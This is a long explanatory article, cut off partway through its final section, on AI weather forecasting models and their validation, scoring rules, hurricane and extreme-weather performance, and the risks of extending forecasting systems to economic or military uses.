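# AI Forecasting of Weather and the Economy, and the Risks of Extending AI Systems to High-Stakes Tasks

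## Forecasts, validation and what it means to extend a system

Weather services issue daily forecasts from artificial intelligence (AI) models that they trained on past weather. Central banks are trying similar methods to forecast growth and inflation, and armed forces use AI software that proposes targets and helps coordinate units. The weather systems have by far the longest record of checked predictions. Their success raises the question of whether people should trust a system that forecasts one thing well to do something else, where a mistake does more harm.

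People also generalize from AI's failures. In *AI can't even forecast inflation*, a newsletter article for investors, Klement discussed OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense and asked how anyone could trust the company's model to forecast an adversary's actions when it forecasts inflation so badly. This is a fair objection to the idea that a capable model is capable at everything. But a bad inflation forecast doesn't really measure how a model would perform on a battlefield, just as a good rain forecast doesn't measure how well it would predict inflation. Whether people argue from success or failure, they are applying a result from a task that has a test to one that doesn't. How far the result generalizes depends partly on the kind of system that produced it.

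### Three kinds of system

A *specialised model* is trained to make only one kind of prediction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has run a current example since 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the model's technical description, the model produces a 15-day global forecast four times a day. It takes in the recent state of the atmosphere as numbers on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart and predicts the state six hours later. It repeats this step 60 times to cover the 15 days. ECMWF also still runs its physical model, the IFS, which does *numerical weather prediction*, meaning that it forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a computer. The AI model depends on the IFS because each AI forecast starts from the IFS's estimate of the current weather.

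A *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model, accepts requests on almost any subject. In *MaRCo@BIS*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), Perez-Cruz (2026) set up an off-the-shelf coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs, for the statistical work of central-bank economists. Perez-Cruz supplied it with plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard economic models and a tested reference library. The checks on the dictionary and library do not establish whether the resulting forecasts are accurate.

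A *decision-support system* combines data and models to recommend actions for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US armed forces, brings together satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff plan a response. Such a system may contain several predictive models, but the officer receives a recommendation, which is harder to judge right or wrong than a forecast temperature.

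In practice, a product can combine specialised and general-purpose systems. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced that a new specialised weather model would supply forecasts to the Gemini app, Google's general-purpose assistant. The app may then give a very good answer about Saturday's rain, but mostly because of the weather model, so the answer is no evidence of how well the app would forecast next quarter's economic growth.

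### What a test covers

A *validated task* is the combination of inputs, predicted quantity, conditions and use for which someone has tested a system and found it adequate. *Scope extension* means using the system outside that combination, by changing the conditions, the predicted quantity, the use or the authority people give the system.

Changing the input data can make an AI model's forecasts worse even if the model stays the same and the change is part of an improvement. ECMWF was upgrading the IFS while it prepared the May 2026 upgrade of its AI ensemble, and it found that the old AI model forecast less well when it started from the new IFS's experimental data. ECMWF (2026) explained in its notes on the upgrade that it therefore had to switch both systems on the same day, after adjusting the new AI model on data from the new IFS.

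Each predicted quantity needs its own test because accuracy on one variable, such as air temperature, does not establish accuracy on another. The same upgrade added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover to the AI system. ECMWF compared both with the physical model's forecasts and reported that the single-forecast version of the AI system performed better on each.

Conditions include place, season and how far ahead the forecast reaches. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns of unphysical artefacts at long range, particularly beyond ten days and under high ground, and shows one beneath the Andes on day 15. So a good score on day 3 doesn't guarantee a good score on day 15, even for the same variable in the same run.

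How a forecast is used also matters, and this is the easiest part to overlook because the forecast itself stays the same when its use changes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a study that valued ECMWF's physical and AI forecasts of extreme temperature and wind by what they were worth to users. The physical model caught more of the extremes, which made it the better choice for users who could protect themselves cheaply. The AI model gave fewer false alarms, which made it the better choice for users for whom protection was expensive.

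Using a forecast to plan a picnic and using the same forecast to issue a storm warning are different tasks, and providers draw this line themselves. Google's announcement of WeatherNext 3 ends by referring readers to their national weather service for severe weather warnings and public safety advice. The UK's national service, the Met Office, is assessing the model in experimental settings, but its own warnings still rest on physics-based forecasts, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*.

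### Training data and out-of-sample tests

Most AI weather models train on *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physical model. ECMWF trained its current AI ensemble on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on its operational analyses, and some prototype data from the new IFS, for 2018 to 2024. A large model can fit its training data closely, so a good score on those years would be little evidence that it can forecast new weather.

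The informative check is an *out-of-sample test*, which uses outcomes the model could not have seen in training. ECMWF published scorecards for January to March 2026, which are properly out of sample because the training data end a full year earlier. However, they cover only one northern winter, and they compare the new version with the old one, which doesn't show whether the new version is good enough for a particular purpose.

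Developers of a weather model know which dates are in its training data, but a language model is trained on text from a large part of the internet, including old inflation figures and newspaper accounts of what happened next. A test on past years may therefore measure recall rather than forecasting skill. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting each model's estimate before the official figure comes out.

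### Probabilities and calibration

Simply stating that it will rain tomorrow doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Weather services show uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same time. The more these forecasts differ, the more uncertain the prediction. ECMWF's AI ensemble has 51 members, which ECMWF (2025) describes as different forecasts with slight variations. If 17 of the 51 predict rain in a town, the ensemble's probability of rain there is one third.

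*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over all the days with a 30% forecast, it should rain on about 30%. ECMWF lists "over-dispersion" among the known faults of its AI ensemble. For several variables, the ensemble members lie further apart, on average, than the error of their mean justifies, so the forecasts express too much doubt. Human forecasters have often been overconfident. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) groups 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed at most half the time in every group, including the one for probabilities of 0.8 and above.

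A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a place where three days in ten are wet, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The usual aim, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) puts it, is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In a sharp forecast, the probabilities are concentrated, close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

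### The Brier score, worked

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single number that rewarded both qualities and that forecasters could not game. He knew the problem at first hand: under many scoring systems a forecaster did better by "hedging" than by stating an honest view. His score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened. In its modern form for yes-or-no events,

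BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability for day i, yᵢ is 1 if the day was wet and 0 if it was dry, and n is the number of days. Zero is perfect and lower is better.

If three days out of ten are wet, a constant forecast of 0.3 is off by 0.7 on each wet day and by 0.3 on each dry day, so it scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. (Brier used the same case and got 0.42 because he added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain".) A second forecaster says 0.8 on two of the wet days and 0.1 on the other eight days.

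| Days | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | wet | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | wet | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.1 | dry | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The total is 0.96, which gives a score of 0.096. *Skill* is the fractional improvement over a reference forecast, here 1 − 0.096/0.21, or about 0.54. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the constant forecast has a skill of 0. The one missed wet day accounts for 84% of the second forecaster's error.

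The skill score depends on the reference forecast. As Brier pointed out, nobody knows in advance that exactly three of the next ten days will be wet. If climate records had suggested a 0.2 chance of a wet day, a constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.22, and the same forecaster's skill would be 0.56. Any claim that a system has skill is therefore incomplete without the reference forecast.

The Brier score is a *proper score*, which forecasters optimise, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), which means that if a forecaster believes the probabilities are Q, reporting any other P cannot lower the expected penalty. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute gap between probability and outcome as an example of an improper score.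 On the ten days above, a constant forecast of 0.3 has an average absolute gap of 0.42, while a constant forecast of zero has 0.30. Under that rule, a forecaster who expects rain on three days in ten would do best by forecasting a zero chance of rain every day.

A proper score doesn't include the user's costs. Suppose a builder can cover a site for 11% of what a soaking would cost, and so covers it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.11. With the constant forecast, the builder covers the site on all ten days, which costs as much as 1.1 soakings. With the second forecaster, the builder covers it twice, for 0.22, and takes one full soaking on the missed day, for a total of 1.22. The second forecaster has a skill of 0.54 but leaves this builder slightly worse off. If covering costs 20% of a soaking, the second forecaster is better for the builder, with a total of 1.4 against 2.0 for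 the constant forecast. Ten days are far too few to judge any real forecaster, but the example shows why a forecast can only be called "adequate" for a particular use. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so evaluators have to choose a score that suits the application.

### From yes-or-no events to quantities

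Temperature and growth are amounts, and for these meteorologists mostly use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). One way to think of it is to ask a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold (will it be at most 20 degrees, at most 21, and so on), work out the squared error of the forecast probability for each, and add them all up:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here x is the observed value, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast names a single value, the result is the absolute difference between that value and x.

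*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI forecasts of extreme weather, illustrates the CRPS with a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of one degree, on a day that reaches 43 °C. This forecast scores about 1.45 degrees, against 2 for a single-value forecast of 41 °C. Had the day reached exactly 41 °C, the single-value forecast would have scored zero, the best possible score, and the bell-shaped one about 0.23. Including uncertainty therefore worsens the score slightly when the central guess is right and improves it by more when the guess is well off. Developers also train models on this kind of score. The first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble was trained to minimise a variant of the CRPS, so its training already rewarded honest probabilities.

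### Weather, the economy and war

These methods all require outcomes, which become available at very different rates in the three domains. The Met Office processes more than 50 billion weather observations a day. Forecasters can check a one-day forecast the next day, at thousands of places, and the forecast does not affect the weather. Errors range from an unpredicted shower to a missed storm warning, which can lead to deaths, but a weather service can usually find out that it was wrong and by how much.

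Forecasts of a country's quarterly economic growth can be checked against only four results a year, which statisticians may later revise. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reported that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank had an average error of 0.22 percentage points on quarterly growth, against 0.21 for the bank's economists. At four results a year, it would probably take decades to tell a gap that small from luck. Published forecasts can also change the economy they predict, because firms and households act on them and a central bank may change its interest rate in response. A mistake can therefore spread through a whole economy before anyone recognises it.

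Military outcomes are even rarer and often impossible to establish. After a strike, there may be no reliable account of who was in the building. An adversary also has a strong reason to learn what the software detects, then hide or fake it. The worst errors kill people who should not have died, and a better recommendation the next day cannot reverse those deaths.

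## AI weather forecasting and the case for relying on it

Every global weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only parts of the atmosphere, so weather centres combine the latest measurements with a short forecast they made a few hours earlier, which fills the gaps. Meteorologists call this step *data assimilation* and its result the *analysis*.

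In numerical weather prediction, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity will change in each box over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Many clouds are smaller than the boxes, so scientists approximate their effects with simpler formulas.

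### Replacing the equations

An AI weather model usually keeps the analysis and replaces the calculation that follows it. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early example from Google DeepMind. The model takes in snapshots of the global atmosphere from now and six hours ago, and outputs a snapshot for six hours ahead. Each snapshot holds 227 numbers, such as the temperature and wind at various heights, for each of about a million points. Like ECMWF's AI ensemble, the model then uses its own output as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

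GraphCast learned to forecast from past weather data, without being given the equations of atmospheric physics. Its developers trained it on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals. In training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what came next in the archive and adjusts the model's 36.7 million internal numbers to reduce the error. Errors in one six-hour step carry into the next, so the developers gradually lengthened the training forecasts from one step to twelve, or three days.

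AI weather models learn directly from decades of archived weather, which physical models can't do. A physical model improves when scientists refine it or run it on a bigger computer.

### Squared error and blurring

The developers trained GraphCast to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. When the weather is uncertain, this favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average can't occur. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 40 knots to one and leaving the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 knots at each town the other half, so its average squared error is 800. A forecast of 20 knots for both towns is always wrong by 20 knots, so its squared error is only 400.

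Lam and colleagues found this blurring in GraphCast's forecasts, and it grew with lead time. Physical models don't blur in this way, so the researchers tested whether blurring alone explained GraphCast's good scores. They blurred both models' forecasts to get the best score from each, and GraphCast still scored better on 88% of their comparisons.

### Models that produce ensembles

Newer models avoid the problem by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one blurred one. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) uses *diffusion*, the technique behind many AI image generators. For each 12-hour step, it starts with random noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two latest snapshots, until it looks like a plausible state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeating the process produces an ensemble. A 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes,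 and multiple chips can produce many forecasts in parallel.

WeatherNext 2, a later Google DeepMind model, uses a cheaper method that *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced. It combines four separately trained networks and makes small random changes within each to generate more members. Each six-hour step needs one pass through a network, whereas GenCast needs 39 for a 12-hour step. The developers train it on the CRPS, much as ECMWF did with its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. For an ensemble with members xᵢ and an outcome y, the score works out as

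CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

which is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other. The subtraction gives the members a reason to stay apart. In the example of the two towns, an ensemble in which every member predicts 20 knots scores 20 at each town. If half the members predict 40 knots and half predict calm, the score is 20 − 10 = 10, so this training favours the honest split.

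CRPS scores each place and each variable separately, which may be a weakness, because nothing in the training directly forces a storm's winds to match its central pressure. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked this on the tropical cyclones of 2025. Strong winds go with low pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis, −0.83 in WeatherNext 2's forecasts and −0.84 in those of GenCast, whose training does cover the whole atmosphere jointly. WeatherNext 2 had apparently learned most of the relationship anyway.

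### The launch claims

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with ECMWF's best single physical forecast on weather from 2018. GraphCast was significantly better on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physical ensemble on weather from 2019, and GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. They also estimated the forecasts' value to someone deciding whether to prepare for extreme heat the next day, if preparing cost one twentieth of the loss it would prevent. GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as the physical ensemble's.

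These percentages are less decisive than they seem. The targets are closely related, so a model that predicts pressure well on day 5 will probably predict it well on day 6 too. Neither count includes rain, because both teams doubted the quality of ERA5's rainfall data.

Both AI models also started from ERA5, which ECMWF assembles after the event, so the tests didn't reproduce the conditions of real-time forecasting. The researchers scored the AI models against ERA5 and the physical forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis. This was reasonable, because the physical forecasts would have started with an error if scored against ERA5, but it makes the comparison less direct. The launch results justified trying these models in daily use, but the case for relying on them rests mainly on what has happened since.

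### Results at ECMWF and NOAA

ECMWF launched a single-forecast version of AIFS in February 2025 and the ensemble in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both were more accurate than their physical counterparts on most variables, with errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range (up to 15 days). Rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra lead time. The physical model was a strong baseline, since a recent upgrade had improved its ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

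The gains were uneven. ECMWF's advisory committee, which represents its member states, noted that AIFS forecast temperature especially well in settled winter weather and improved wind forecasts more over flat ground than over complex terrain. It also noted a small drop in skill over the previous 12 months for AIFS and several other AI models. The year's weather may simply have been harder to predict.

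The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three AI-based weather forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS produces a single forecast, AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 members, and HGEFS combines those 31 with the 31 members of NOAA's physical ensemble. NOAA built AIGFS by training GraphCast further on its own analyses. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's main physical model, the GFS. AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing resources of the physical ensemble.

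The evidence on accuracy is thinner. NOAA credits AIGEFS with an extra 18 to 24 hours of skill in one part of its announcement and calls its skill "comparable" to that of the physical ensemble in another, and these can't both be the general result. In *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast*, Shi, Bentley and colleagues found that AIGFS predicted large-scale pressure patterns better than the GFS, by a statistically significant margin, and had a smaller temperature bias over the United States.

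The hybrid HGEFS did better than either its AI or its physical component on most measures. A plausible reason is that AI and physical models make partly different mistakes, so combining them offsets some of each model's errors. If so, AI forecasts are more useful to a centre that keeps its physical model than to one that replaces it.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts provide the clearest outside check on Google DeepMind's models, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of NOAA, publishes the errors of its own forecasts and of the models it consults. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows average errors in the storm's position (*track*), in nautical miles, and in its strongest winds (*intensity*), in knots.

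| Forecast | NHC official | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physical | NOAA GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Atlantic intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
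| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had 18% less error than the official forecasts, but its five-day forecasts were no more accurate than the official ones. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official forecasts in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. In nearly every comparison, DeepMind's forecasts were much more accurate than those of both global physical models.

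The samples are small. The five-day rows are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm. They also leave out the season's first storms, because DeepMind's forecasts weren't yet available. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate human forecasts from AI ones either. According to the National Weather Service, the hurricane center tested AI models and then began using them as guidance during the season. Some of the official forecast's accuracy may therefore come from DeepMind.

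Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, is the best-known case. Four days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the hurricane center predicted that it would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane. According to NOAA, the predicted position was off by only 11 nautical miles. NOAA's slides also rank DeepMind's model as the best individual model for Melissa's track. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the model also helped forecasters predict the storm's rapid strengthening. It probably did, but forecasters had several models available, so we can't know how well they would have done without it.

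The same announcement summarises a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026, which Google lists as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*. The researchers tested WeatherNext Cyclones, the version that ran during the hurricane season, on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind says this one-day gain is equivalent to roughly a decade of progress in forecasting.

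Cangialosi and Martinez are among that paper's co-authors, along with other hurricane specialists who helped Google DeepMind evaluate the model. The official errors are calculated by fixed rules, so this is no reason to doubt them, but it makes tests by unconnected groups more valuable. In one such test, Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mainly at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physical ensemble on the hurricane-strength storms of 2025. They scored how much probability each gave to the places where the storm went. WeatherNext 2 did better on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. They tested only storms that formed, so the result doesn't count false alarms.

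The lead seems to have lasted into 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported preliminary figures up to 6 September, in which DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the hurricane center's at five days and its intensity errors were about the same. In early October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. DeepMind's model was less accurate than the hurricane center's blend of models in forecasting Isaias's strength.

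### Lead time, cost and access

An extra day of warning matters most when preparation is slow, as in evacuating a city. AI models also take little compute to run, so a centre can run far larger ensembles. Google DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, up from 50 in 2025. If an outcome has a true probability of 1%, an ensemble of 50 accurate members has about a 60% chance of missing it entirely, while an ensemble of 1,000 has almost no chance of missing it. However, a larger ensemble doesn't correct a bias that its members share.

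AI models that are cheap to run could also help countries that can't afford a supercomputer. An official at NOAA's Weather Program Office told Fortune (2025) that AI would "democratize weather modeling". Google DeepMind has released WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model for anyone to use, along with a small version that runs in a free online notebook. Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, shows an AI forecast that takes two minutes, compared with an hour for the physical one. He also shows a "Forecast-in-a-box" that ECMWF is developing for users to run on their own machines.

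This is a strong argument, but access to a model is not evidence that it works locally. In ECMWF's comparison, AIFS's advantage in temperature and wind was greatest over Europe. A weather service in the tropics would need to check the model's accuracy in its own region, which takes good local observations and trained staff as well as the free software.

### Weak storms and coarse rain

AIFS's worst known fault is that it makes tropical cyclones too weak. In 2025 it predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physical model but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its record on tracks is therefore not a reason to trust its intensity forecasts. Physical models can also predict intensity poorly. ECMWF's had a three-day error of 29.6 knots for Atlantic storms, only slightly better than the 31.0 knots of a simple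 statistical baseline.

The training data is partly responsible. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produced winds closer to ERA5's than to those of ECMWF's operational analysis, even after further training on that analysis. The training method also matters. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared versions of a model and found that training over several steps at a time, as for the operational AIFS, improved tracks but weakened the predicted storms. A version without the multi-step training kept most of the improvement in track and beat the physical model on intensity beyond 36 hours.

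Both causes have possible remedies. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather, which probably explains much of its better intensity record. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes another approach, in which a second model learns the errors that AIFS tends to make and corrects them. On 2025 storms outside the training data, the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading systems. As of September 2026 the correction applied only to the single forecast, so Lowry advised readers to remain wary of weak storms in the AI ensemble.

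Fine-scale rain is a more serious limitation for AIFS. Its grid spacing is about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical model, so one AIFS grid box covers about as much area as twelve of the physical model's. A cloudburst a few kilometres wide largely disappears when rain is averaged over a box that size. AIFS has better rain scores overall, but they are weak evidence that it can forecast flash floods in a small valley. The physical model "remains indispensable" for high-resolution fields, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

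### Opaque errors and jumps between runs

When a physical model goes wrong, scientists can look for the equation or approximation responsible, but an AI model has no such parts to inspect. In the story KJZZ carried, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this makes forecasters uncomfortable because they want to know why a model gets the right answer. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how a model with a 28-kilometre grid predicts intensity so well. Opacity doesn't make a well-tested forecast wrong, but it matters more in unfamiliar conditions, where forecasters have neither a track record nor an understanding of the model to rely on. Researchers can still find causes by experiment, as ECMWF did with its weak storms, but this takes months, which is too slow for a forecaster who has only hours.

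The evidence on whether AI forecasts jump more between runs than physical ones is mixed. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* quotes Dan Brown of the hurricane center as saying that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next. Lowry describes DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in 2026 as erratic, although their average error was still well below the hurricane center's. But physical models also jump, and ECMWF's advisory committee found AI forecasts "less jumpy" than physical ones. Jumps are therefore a weak reason to prefer physical models and a better one to keep human forecasters, who deliberately give up a little accuracy for a steadier forecast because it is hard to reverse an evacuation order every six hours.

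### What AI models take from physical ones

AI forecasts still depend on the kind of physical model they outperform. ECMWF produced ERA5, the record of past weather used as training data, by running a 2016 version of its physical model inside its data assimilation system, so the data partly reflects that model. Today's AI forecasts also start from an analysis that requires a physical model. Lam and colleagues gave this dependence as one reason GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

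It would be easy for a government to look at NOAA's figure of 0.3% and conclude that it could close the expensive system. But that figure is the cost of running the forecast, and the AI model also needs the observations, the analysis and the archive. What would happen depends on which of these went:

- **The long physical forecasts.** AI forecasts could continue from the same analysis. Users would lose the 9-kilometre detail, NOAA's hybrid would lose half its members, and forecasters would lose a second opinion from a model that makes different mistakes.
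- **Data assimilation.** A model like AIFS or GraphCast would have nothing to start from. The last forecasts would run out in about two weeks and would be poor well before then.
- **Observations.** The analysis would get worse, and AI and physical forecasts would get worse with it. Forecasters would also find it harder to notice, because they check forecasts against the same observations.
- **New reanalysis data.** The harm would be slow. Lam and colleagues tested versions of GraphCast on the weather of 2021. The version whose training data ended in 2017 was still competitive with the physical model on a standard pressure measure, but adding data up to 2020 made it better. Existing models would therefore age over years, and faster if the climate moved away from the one in the archive.

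Developers are trying to reduce this dependence. Chantry says the software that ECMWF shares with its member states is currently used for models that predict directly from observations, among other applications. Such a model might eventually not need a physical forecast as its starting point, but it would still need the satellites, balloons and ground stations just as much.

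## Weather outside the historical record

Developers test their models mostly on weather that resembles something in the training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in that data and the conditions in which people use the model. In a record heatwave, for example, the model takes the same kinds of input and predicts the same quantity for the same users, but the temperature is higher than any in the archive for that place and month. This is a simple form of scope extension because only the conditions change.

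Researchers can also measure this form best, because new records are set somewhere in the world almost every day. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

Theory alone doesn't show whether physical models or AI models will better forecast weather outside the historical record. The equations of air motion hold at 45 °C just as they do at 25 °C, which should favor physical models, since an AI model has only the patterns in a few decades of data. But physical models also contain approximations that scientists adjusted to fit past weather, and an AI model might have learned relationships that hold beyond its data.

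### Removing the strongest storms from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on the whole ERA5 archive for 1979 to 2015, and another on the same archive without any snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale.

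Removing the strong storms also removed a quarter of the data. To check whether the smaller archive caused any difference, the researchers trained a control version that lost a random quarter of the snapshots but kept all the strong storms. They trained every version five times from different random starting values and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

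The full version and the control both forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, cyclones typically stopped strengthening at around 980 hPa. When it was started from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, but every forecast from this version had Lee weakening at first. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

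The restricted version matched the full one on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker storms (Categories 1 and 2). A weather service could have run all of these ordinary tests without discovering that the restricted version would fail on the most dangerous storms.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and on 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the full version. It had apparently learned from strong Atlantic storms. All the versions had also trained on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Such systems get their energy differently, from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere. So the model could apply what it had learned to a new place, but only if the physics was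 similar.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's extreme rain of 2024. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. They probably succeeded because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Weather that breaks a local record can be fairly ordinary in training data that covers the whole globe.

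FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues expect other models to behave the same way but have not tested this. Their result is consistent with the good hurricane forecasts of 2025. The training data for Google DeepMind's cyclone model, the subject of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, included strong storms, whereas the experiment concerns a storm stronger than any in the training data.

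### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on actual records. For each point on the map and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case over land in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

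Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and two other AI models that produce a single forecast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The result was the same for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for daily operational use.

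The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. The underestimate grew almost linearly with how far a temperature went beyond the old record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They also found that the AI models tended to fail on the same events, so a forecaster can't treat forecasts from several of them as independent. They recommended that weather services keep funding and running physical models alongside the AI ones.

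### Why a perfect forecast can look too low

Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on days that turned out to set records, and choosing days by their outcome introduces a separate error. The AI models they tested are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is also why GraphCast's forecasts are blurry.

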